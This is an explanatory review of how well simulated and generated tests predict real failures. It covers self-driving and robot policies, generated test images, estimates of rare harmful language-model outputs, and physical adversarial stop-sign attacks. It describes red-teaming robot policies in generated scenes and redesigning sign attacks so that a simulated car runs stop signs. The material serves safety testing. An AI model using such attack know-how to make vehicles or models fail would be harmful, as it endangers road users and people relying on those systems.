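### The same courses in simulation and on the floor

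Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this comparison using a small car with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances). They tested two control programs, or drivers. The end-to-end driver is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. It learned from 50 laps of real driving in one room. The modular driver uses separate programs to find obstacles with the lidar, plan a path around them and follow that path.

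Each driver had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles. On the easy course, both obstacles stood on straight stretches. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a new track, floor and background.

The team also tested two setups that combine simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves across a real floor, but the driver receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the driver receives real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

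| Driver and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

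The drivers failed 5 of 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 of 29 real ones (24%). Although these rates are fairly close, all five simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulator missed all seven real ones.

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between simulation and reality. If the modular driver were equally likely to fail the hard course in both, all four failures would occur in the real runs only about 4% of the time. The exact match between mixed reality and reality on that course is partly luck, because a driver that fails half the time will fail exactly four of eight runs only 27% of the time. The details of the failures also matched fairly well. In both mixed reality and reality, the car hit obstacles at the same place, although it left the track at slightly different points. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, it failed at a different obstacle.

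### Why the simulator was wrong

To find the cause of the modular driver's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues skipped the lidar step and gave the path planner the true positions of the obstacles. The driver then completed all eight real and all eight simulated runs of the hard course, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planning and steering were therefore good enough, and the failures came from trouble detecting obstacles that appeared late. The simulated lidar data were too clean to reproduce this problem.

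The end-to-end driver has no separate detection step to skip, but the two mixtures suggest a similar cause. On the hard course, the driver failed every run with a real car and simulated images, and succeeded in every run with real images and simulated obstacles. So the simulated images caused the false alarms, not the simulated motion of the car. The network had learned from real photographs, which looked very different from the simulated images. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated images scored about 0.2 against real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.8 to 0.9. In the new room, the simulation instead missed real failures, probably because it didn't reproduce whatever made the real room unfamiliar to the network.

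The simulated motion was also wrong. Under the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Although these errors were large and easy to measure, they seem to have had little effect on which runs failed, so correcting the simulator's physics first would probably have left the same false alarms.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the gap may have been larger than usual because their car was small, their tracks were simple and their simulator was not fully photorealistic. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators. They suggest using the mixed set-ups to replay failures first found in simulation. This would remove many false alarms, but it can't recover hidden failures, which don't appear in simulation and so would never be replayed.

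### How the driving industry deals with the gap

Companies can't simply give up simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a driving system would have to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

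The survey covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in driving. About 76% try to reduce it, mostly by making the scenarios, the other road users or the sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies (26%) report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic its images are can't show whether the car would crash in the same places. According to the survey, reducing one discrepancy doesn't establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same verdict. The small car illustrates this, since vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed almost all of the error in the car's motion but none of the end-to-end driver's five false alarms.

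For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test driving systems. Eight said they combine simulated and physical set-ups. They use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous ones. They then add real computing hardware, a real vehicle, a closed proving ground and finally public roads, often returning to an earlier stage when the software changes. One practitioner said that simulation may be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware faults or delays.

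The interviewees also named the fidelity of simulation as one limit on their confidence in test results. Seven of them were contacts of the research team, so the sample may not represent the industry, but the practice they describe makes sense given the small-car results. Tests on a proving ground or a public road can reveal a failure that every simulated run missed, but only in situations the vehicle meets there, and companies prefer to leave rare dangerous situations to simulation.

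### Red-teaming inside a generated video

A world model is a network trained to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The robot's policy chooses actions based on the predicted images, and the world model predicts the next images from those actions. A tester can create a new scene by editing a photograph, without modeling objects in 3D or writing down the physics.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system by further training the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. The system simulates the whole attempt, while RoboART evaluates only the first image.

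The team checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, which covered five tasks and eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. To test unfamiliar conditions, they edited photographs to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and set up the same scenes on real tables. For the policy that did best under ordinary conditions, the system correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance least, the cloth more and the new object most.

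The mean maximum rank violation measures errors in this ranking. For each condition, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all conditions. Suppose three conditions have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and predicted rates of 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the first correctly but swaps the other two, which are really 10 points apart, so the violation is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 7 points. The Veo system's violation across the scene changes was 6 points, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This is encouraging, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

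A simulator can do well on both measures even if its predicted success rates are wrong, and these predictions were consistently too low. The simulated robot failed more often than the real one, so failures that occurred only in simulation must have outnumbered those that occurred only in reality. Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. The videos did suggest why the robot had trouble with new objects. For instance, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a more familiar banana.

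For red-teaming, the team generated pairs of a scene and an instruction and filtered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and the tester had to need both the image and the instruction to work out what was safe. The pair also had to leave a choice open, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it down. The team excluded instructions that are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because an ordinary filter could reject those without running the policy.

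They then ran the policy in the generated scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These two finds are real, and looking for them on hardware would have been risky. But two successes don't establish a recurrence rate, because Choromanski and colleagues don't say how many scenes they searched or how many unsafe predictions they tried to reproduce. They also rebuilt scenes in which the video had shown danger, but to find dangers that the video didn't show, they would have had to rebuild some scenes that had looked safe.

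### When the generated world breaks

The Veo system sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. It also has trouble with small objects in contact. Its videos last only eight seconds, so they can't show failures that develop later.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors can turn into false alarms. If a policy picks up the correct object and the world model then makes it vanish, a judge that can answer only "success" or "failure" will record a failure by the policy. RoboWorld instead has a vision-language model score each video from 0 to 5 by how far the robot got. The vision-language model assesses progress from two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera only to spot errors by the world model, because the wrist view moves quickly and contains the most errors.

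Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 videos of eight policies and compared the average scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation was 0.989, and the rank correlation was 0.970. The rank correlation was lower when the judge gave only success or failure (0.922), and lower still when it also used the wrist camera to judge success (0.862).

The scoring works well for ranking policies but is less useful for finding failures. A score of 4 can mean that the policy nearly finished the task and then failed, or that the world model broke down after the robot had touched the object. It makes sense to give both rollouts the same partial credit in a ranking, but only the first contains a failure that an engineer should fix. Jeon and colleagues also say that keeping objects consistent during long contact remains difficult, so simulated failures in which an object slips or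 turns in the gripper are probably among the least trustworthy.

They also edited real scenes to look like places where few people could test a robot, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these 746 scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Changing the surroundings therefore left the ranking mostly intact inside the world model. No robot ran in a real mine, so we don't know whether the ranking there would be the same. If dust or darkness affected one policy much more than the others, a good simulator should produce a lower correlation.

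### Whether world models reproduce the right failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how policies fail as well as how often. It compared each model with a reference environment whose results it treated as correct. For most of the benchmark, the reference was a conventional simulator. Those comparisons show how well a world model imitates the simulator, which could itself differ from reality.

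The benchmark has three tests. The first compares how often a policy chooses the wrong action, such as reaching for the wrong object, and how often it chooses the right action but carries it out badly, such as by dropping the object. The second compares the stages at which failures occur, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The third takes two nearly identical scenes in which the policy's success rates differ sharply, and checks whether the world model predicts the difference.

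Zhang and colleagues also ran the policies a second time in the reference simulator and compared the two sets of runs to measure how much they disagree by chance alone. The table gives the results for five policies on 20 tasks with RoboTwin, a simulated two-armed robot.

| | Reference against itself | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
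| Correlation of failures at each stage | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |
| Error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 points | 34 points |
| Correct direction when an object moves | 100% | 69% | 49% |
| Correct direction when an object turns | 95% | 59% | 26% |
| Correct direction when an object changes size | 100% | 76% | 29% |

The model with the highest correlation for success rates (0.597) had a correlation of only 0.052 for where policies fail. The other six models had correlations of at most 0.26 for success rates. All these correlations are far below RoboWorld's 0.989, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, while RoboWorld compared averages over many tasks. Averaging can cancel errors that matter to someone investigating one task.

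To measure the error in where a policy fails, the benchmark adds up the differences over all the stages:

stage error = Σ |share of reference runs that fail at the stage − share of predicted runs that fail there|

In one task, a robot had to arrange three blocks by size. In the reference simulator, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of its runs and while placing a block in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. The total error, which adds up the differences between predicted and reference rates across all eight stages, was 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, with 0.60 from grasping the smallest block and 0.30 from placing. An engineer who trusted DreamDojo would probably work on placing when the main problem was grasping.

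For the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 points in ten runs each. They chose 60 pairs and measured the rates again with new runs, so that lucky results wouldn't inflate the differences. In 95.2% of the comparisons between a world model and a pair, the model understated the size of the change. For example, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

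The 95.2% figure is less informative than it looks. A model can't overstate a drop from 100% to 0%, so for such a pair any error in the size of the drop is an understatement. The world models also ran only at the two chosen points. A model that predicted the collapse at 100 degrees instead of 80 would miss the change between 60 and 80, though it might still help a tester who tried a few more angles. The frequent errors about which scene is worse are stronger evidence against the models.

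A world model can also understate a change without making the policy look safe. On LIBERO, the other simulated benchmark, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70% when a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees. Three world models predicted 0% success at both angles, so they missed the change and would have given a red team false alarms at both.

The only real-robot results come from a humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes. Zhang and colleagues recorded 50 real attempts for each of four policy versions on each task, and compared the results with those from six world models. The models' average error in how often each type of failure occurred ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points. If the true frequency were 30%, chance alone would produce a difference of about 7 points between two sets of 50 runs, so the best models may have done quite well. This part of the benchmark has no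 second set of real runs to confirm that.

The stage errors were larger, from 0.34 to 0.83, and the best model depended on the task. A2World's predictions of where the four versions failed had a correlation of 0.47 with reality for sweeping, but only 0.05 for collecting clothes. With just four versions, unrelated numbers would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time, so these figures are weak evidence for or against any one model. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with sharp changes in success only in simulation, so it is still unknown whether a world model can find the point at which a real robot starts to fail.

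### What each study ran on hardware

Hardware tests of the conditions that failed in simulation can reveal false alarms. To find failures that the simulation missed, a team also has to test conditions in which it expects the robot to succeed, and several studies did not. Geometric Red-Teaming, for example, compared the damaged shapes with the originals, but did not print any new shapes that the robot had handled successfully in simulation.

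| Study | What ran on hardware | What this checked | Included new conditions expected to go well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Two drivers on three courses | Failing and successful conditions | Yes |
| RoboART | Twelve changes to the scene, then a retrained policy | Predicted success rates | Yes |
| RoboMD | Four objects | Predicted order of failure | Yes |
| Q-DEG | Two ordinary tasks | Only the retrained policy | No |
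| Q-DIG | Four reworded instructions | Success rates from simulation, including failing conditions | Yes |
| Geometric Red-Teaming | Four printed shapes, then a retrained policy | Failing conditions | No |
| Choromanski and colleagues, scene changes | Four kinds of change | Predicted success rates | Yes |
| Choromanski and colleagues, red-teaming | Two hazardous scenes | Failing conditions | No |
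| Jeon and colleagues | Existing leaderboard trials | Only the average ranking of policies | Yes, but not compared one by one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two tasks with four policy versions | Types and stages of failure | Yes, but only under ordinary conditions |

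## When the failures found are invalid, rare or harmless

A failure that recurs on real hardware can still be a poor guide to what needs fixing, because the situation may almost never come up in use, or the rest of the machine may correct the mistake before it does any harm. Tests that use generated images may also be invalid, because an image may have no right answer or a different one from what the tester expected.

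### Moving a point in a latent space

A tool can test a classifier of handwritten digits by taking a point in an image generator's latent space that produces a 5, changing some of the point's coordinates, and giving the classifier the image generated from the new point. The tool keeps 5 as the correct label without checking the new image, so it records a failure if the classifier labels that image a 6.

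The latent space doesn't mark where the 5s end, though. Suppose the point (0, 0) yields a clear 5 and (4, 0) a clear 6, and the gap at the digit's lower left gradually closes between them. At (1, 0), a person would still read a 5, so the answer "6" is a mistake. At (3, 0), a person would read a 6, so the same answer is correct, but the tool still counts it as a failure. At (2, 0), there may be no right answer.

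Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often the failures found by test generators are invalid. They ran five generators and collected only images that the tools counted as failures. Two people then labelled each image or said that no label applied. An image was valid if people could recognise it as something the classifier is meant to handle. The table shows the results for house numbers, where every image started as a 5 and each tool supplied 100 images.

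| Generator | What it changes | Valid images | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, very slightly | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A point in a latent space | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The image generator's early layers | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's images mostly looked like real house numbers, but few were still 5s. Only about 8% of its recorded failures (9% of 90%) were recognisable 5s that the classifier got wrong. Some of the others may also have been errors, since the classifier could have labelled an image that had become a 1 as a 7, but the tool cannot identify such errors.

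Searching the latent space probably doesn't explain all of these label changes. DLFuzz barely changes the image, yet people no longer saw a 5 in half of its valid images. House-number photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so people might have misread some of the originals too. On handwritten digits, which are much clearer, DLFuzz kept the label 99% of the time and Sinvad 58%.

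Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the list without checking where this leads. Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, and Riccio and Tonella think this is why it did better on harder images. With photographs of pizza, all 20 images from Feature Perturbations were valid and still showed pizza. The two assessors agreed about only ten of Sinvad's 20, and they rejected four of those ten.

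### Automatic checks for validity

Having people check every image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched human judgement 78% of the time.

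That agreement is worse than it sounds, because a validator that accepted every image would have matched the assessors 90% of the time. Across all the generators and datasets, the assessors agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid. Of the 95 they rejected, one validator caught 40 and the other 29, and neither caught any of the invalid handwritten digits or photographs.

The validators respond to low-level features that don't determine whether an image is recognisable. They rejected many readable handwritten digits because the backgrounds contained some grey noise, while the training images all have black backgrounds. They accepted incoherent patchworks of photographic detail because each patch looked normal. They also can't detect a changed label, since a 5 that has turned into a 1 is still a valid image of a digit.

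Newer image generators may reduce the patchworks, but their sharper images can still show the wrong digit. According to *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), the latent spaces of diffusion models give much more faithful and stable images than those of older generators, but random changes to them still offer little control over the result.

### Trading variety for validity

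One way to get more valid images is to stay close to the middle of the latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls a point w towards the average point w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, the point w stays where it is. With ψ = 0.5, it moves halfway to w̄, so if w̄ is (0, 0) and w is (2, 4), it moves to (1, 2). Images generated from points moved closer to w̄ look more typical and vary less.

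For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images of handwritten digits that changed the classifier's answer. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class, so an image that had turned into a different digit counted as invalid. The researchers measured variety as the average visual difference between pairs of valid images, using a separate network to compute the differences.

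| Setting | Valid | Variety | Valid failures per 100 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1 (no truncation) | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 3.5 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 9.3 |

Moderate truncation, which restricts the search to digits closer to the average, found more valid failures for the same effort, but those failures were less varied. Such a search could miss failures on the unusual handwriting of some real users.

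The adaptive setting lowers ψ for each starting point only as far as necessary. It was the most efficient on digits and kept the most variety, but 40% of its images were invalid. On small colour photographs, it was hardly better than no truncation. With 25 images per setting, each percentage has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the gap between 44% and 80% is probably real, but the exact order of the settings may not be.

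Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, control the distance more directly. Their method, LATTE, draws a line from the starting image to an image of another class, divides it into ten steps and generates an image a chosen number of steps along. Taking more steps produces more failures, but the gains level off after three or four steps, while the generated image keeps moving away from the starting image. On handwritten digits, its DINOv2 distance rises from 0.11 at step three to about 0.29 at step five. Duan and colleagues chose three steps.

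Duan and colleagues count a failure whenever the classifier's answer changes. But even a perfect classifier would change its answer somewhere along the line of images, because the last one belongs to the other class. They accept that a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, and rely on the low DINOv2 distance to show that the images kept their meaning.

That distance is weak evidence. In the LATTE paper's comparison, Sinvad's digits had an average distance of 0.13, only slightly more than LATTE's 0.11, yet people in Riccio and Tonella's study read 42% of Sinvad's valid digits as something other than a 5. The two studies ran Sinvad separately, so the images weren't the same, but people would need to check LATTE's images in a similar way before anyone can say how many of its failures are errors.

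### Certain failure and frequent failure

A valid failure can still be too rare to matter much. Suppose a robot clears 100,000 cups. It drops 10% of the wet cups and always fails on the few that are stuck to their saucers.

| Condition | Share of cups | Number of cups | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Stuck to saucer | 0.01% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

A search that ranks conditions by failure rate puts the stuck cups first, although the wet ones cause 20 times as many failures. (Q-DEG would discard a scene where every attempt fails, so it might never report the stuck cups at all.)

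Importance sampling corrects the ranking by reweighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), the condition's share in use divided by its share of the tests. Say the search ran 500 tests with each kind of cup, and saw 50 failures with wet cups and 500 with stuck ones. The weighted counts are:

- wet: 50 × (0.02 / 0.5) = 2
- stuck: 500 × (0.0001 / 0.5) = 0.1

Dividing by the 1,000 tests gives 0.002 and 0.0001 failures per cup, or 200 and 10 per 100,000, as in the table.

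The shares of rare conditions are the hardest to measure. A log of 10,000 cups has a 37% chance of containing no stuck cups. But a rough figure is often enough. In this example, stuck cups would have to be more than 20 times as common as the tester thought before they overtook the wet ones.

The tester also has to decide how broadly to define a condition. Any exact scene, with every object in place to the millimetre, almost never recurs, so only a range of scenes, such as all those with cups stuck to their saucers, has a useful frequency. The failure rate then has to cover the whole range, and it will probably be lower than in the one scene that the search picked for its high failure rate.

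Reweighting also can't account for conditions that the search never tried. If the robot fails on 1% of the remaining 97,990 cups, that adds about 980 failures, more than four times as many as the wet and stuck cups cause together.

### Estimating frequency for language models

Reweighting is easier for a language model's answers, because the model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this to estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular query. The method samples answers from a version of the model made less safe, then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to write it. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. A tester would still need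 to know how often people send that query.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sample queries from the same source as the ones the model will receive later. Common kinds of query therefore appear often in the sample, so the researchers don't have to specify a frequency for each query. For each sampled query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

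The forecast relies on a regular pattern in these extremes. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has one of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst query would produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000, compared with about 0.01% in the original 1,000.

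Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful precision for such rare events, but across their main tests of the worst query, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error.

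They also show that a behaviour can be likely overall even if no single query is likely to trigger it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A search for the single worst query would find nothing alarming here.

The main weakness is the assumption that test queries resemble later ones. In the experiments on dangerous substances, a language model wrote all the queries, which the team split into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, so the two matched by design. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. The team acknowledges this and suggests drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial release. A robotics team could sample scenes from a robot's logs, but it would have to run each scene many times to measure a low failure rate.

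### Mistakes that the rest of the car corrects

A component's failure may also have no effect on what the whole system does. This differs from the reality gap because the component does make the mistake in the real world.

Researchers have made many altered stop signs that object detectors fail to recognise, and have usually measured success by the share of camera frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a car would actually drive past such a sign. They printed the signs, filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4, as if from an approaching car, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and removed its detections of the stop sign at those rates.

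The altered signs fooled the detectors in up to 71% of cases, but the car never ran a stop sign at any speed where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, explains much of this. It keeps a sign in memory through occasional misses, so the attack has to hide the sign for many consecutive frames before the car needs to brake. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. The detector still recognised one altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time.

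The 71% figure was also misleading because it is an average over all distances, including those beyond 20 metres, where the detector, YOLO v2, couldn't detect even an unaltered sign. By the same measure, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the alteration added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the whole car into account, and the failures they caused were no longer harmless. The table compares three older attacks with the redesigned versions.

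| Detector | Unaltered sign missed | Sign missed, older attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Car ran the sign, older attack | Car ran the sign, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 66% | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 44% | 53% | 70% | 0% | 40–100% |
| YOLO v5 | 26% | 41% | 62% | 0% | 10–100% |

The detector's overall miss rate is a poor predictor of whether the car will run a stop sign. The older attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign 71% of the time but caused no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid it 62% of the time and made the car run it in all ten runs at 35 mph.

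Whether an error is harmless also depends on the other parts of the car. When the simulated car braked more gently, the older attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An existing attack that hides pedestrians, used without redesign, caused collisions in about 47% of runs. An engineer who dismissed the detector's failures because of the stop-sign result would have to check them again after changing the brakes or the tracker.

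The simulation may also have understated the harm from the older attacks. It removed detections at random, so one miss didn't make the next more likely. With one tracker setting, the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames is one in a million. On a real road, glare or a bad viewing angle could cause several misses in a row.

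### Altered signs and commercial cars

Tests on commercial cars gave a similar result. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried 30 combinations of attack and sign-recognition function on four cars. Of these, 28 had no effect, and two worked every time on one of the cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in earlier work.

Memory is again the likely reason. Once one of these cars has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory even if the camera later misses it. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would keep it hidden through 20 independent frames only 12% of the time. Memory would presumably also help an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection could be enough.

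Each of the 28 combinations was tested in three runs at 5 mph. Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works a third of the time, but 84 runs without a success show that these attacks rarely worked on average. The low speed matters more, because the attacks might do better at ordinary speeds. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but about 2 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has far more chances to recognise a hidden sign at the lower speed.

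An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. This is consistent with the later result, in which one car was also completely vulnerable to two combinations. Together, the results show why we can't infer much about cars in general from success against one car.

### When an unrepresentative failure still matters

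Strange or rare failures can still matter. In the cup example, the stuck cups would deserve attention first if each failure did more than 20 times as much harm, perhaps because the robot throws hot coffee over someone. To support that claim, a tester has to trace the error through the whole system to the harm, as Wang and colleagues did with the stop signs, and put an upper limit on how often the condition occurs. If it hasn't occurred in n independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/n, so 100,000 episodes without a stuck cup would put the limit at about 3 in 100,000.

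An adversary can also make a rare condition common. Almost nobody meets an altered stop sign by chance, but an attacker could put one at a busy junction. What matters is whether someone can create the condition on purpose and whether it reliably affects the system people use. The average success rate of 6.67% understates the risk to owners of the one vulnerable car, because an attacker would choose a combination that works every time. Failed attacks offer only limited reassurance, since the redesigned stop signs raised the violation rate from zero to around 70% on average.

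The hardest claim to establish is that an odd failure reveals a general weakness. Retraining a network on some failures provides some evidence if it fixes others too. The networks that Vekariya and colleagues retrained got most of the held-back failures right, and their accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average. The weakness therefore wasn't specific to the photographs used in retraining. But the held-back images had the same kinds of artificial fog, blur and lighting, so the result doesn't show that the networks will handle real fog better.

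Failures from a different source are a harder test of a retrained model. For example, training π0.5 on Q-DEG's scenes barely helped it on scenes from CMA-ES. The equivalent for an image classifier would be retraining it on artificial fog, then testing it on photographs taken on a foggy day.
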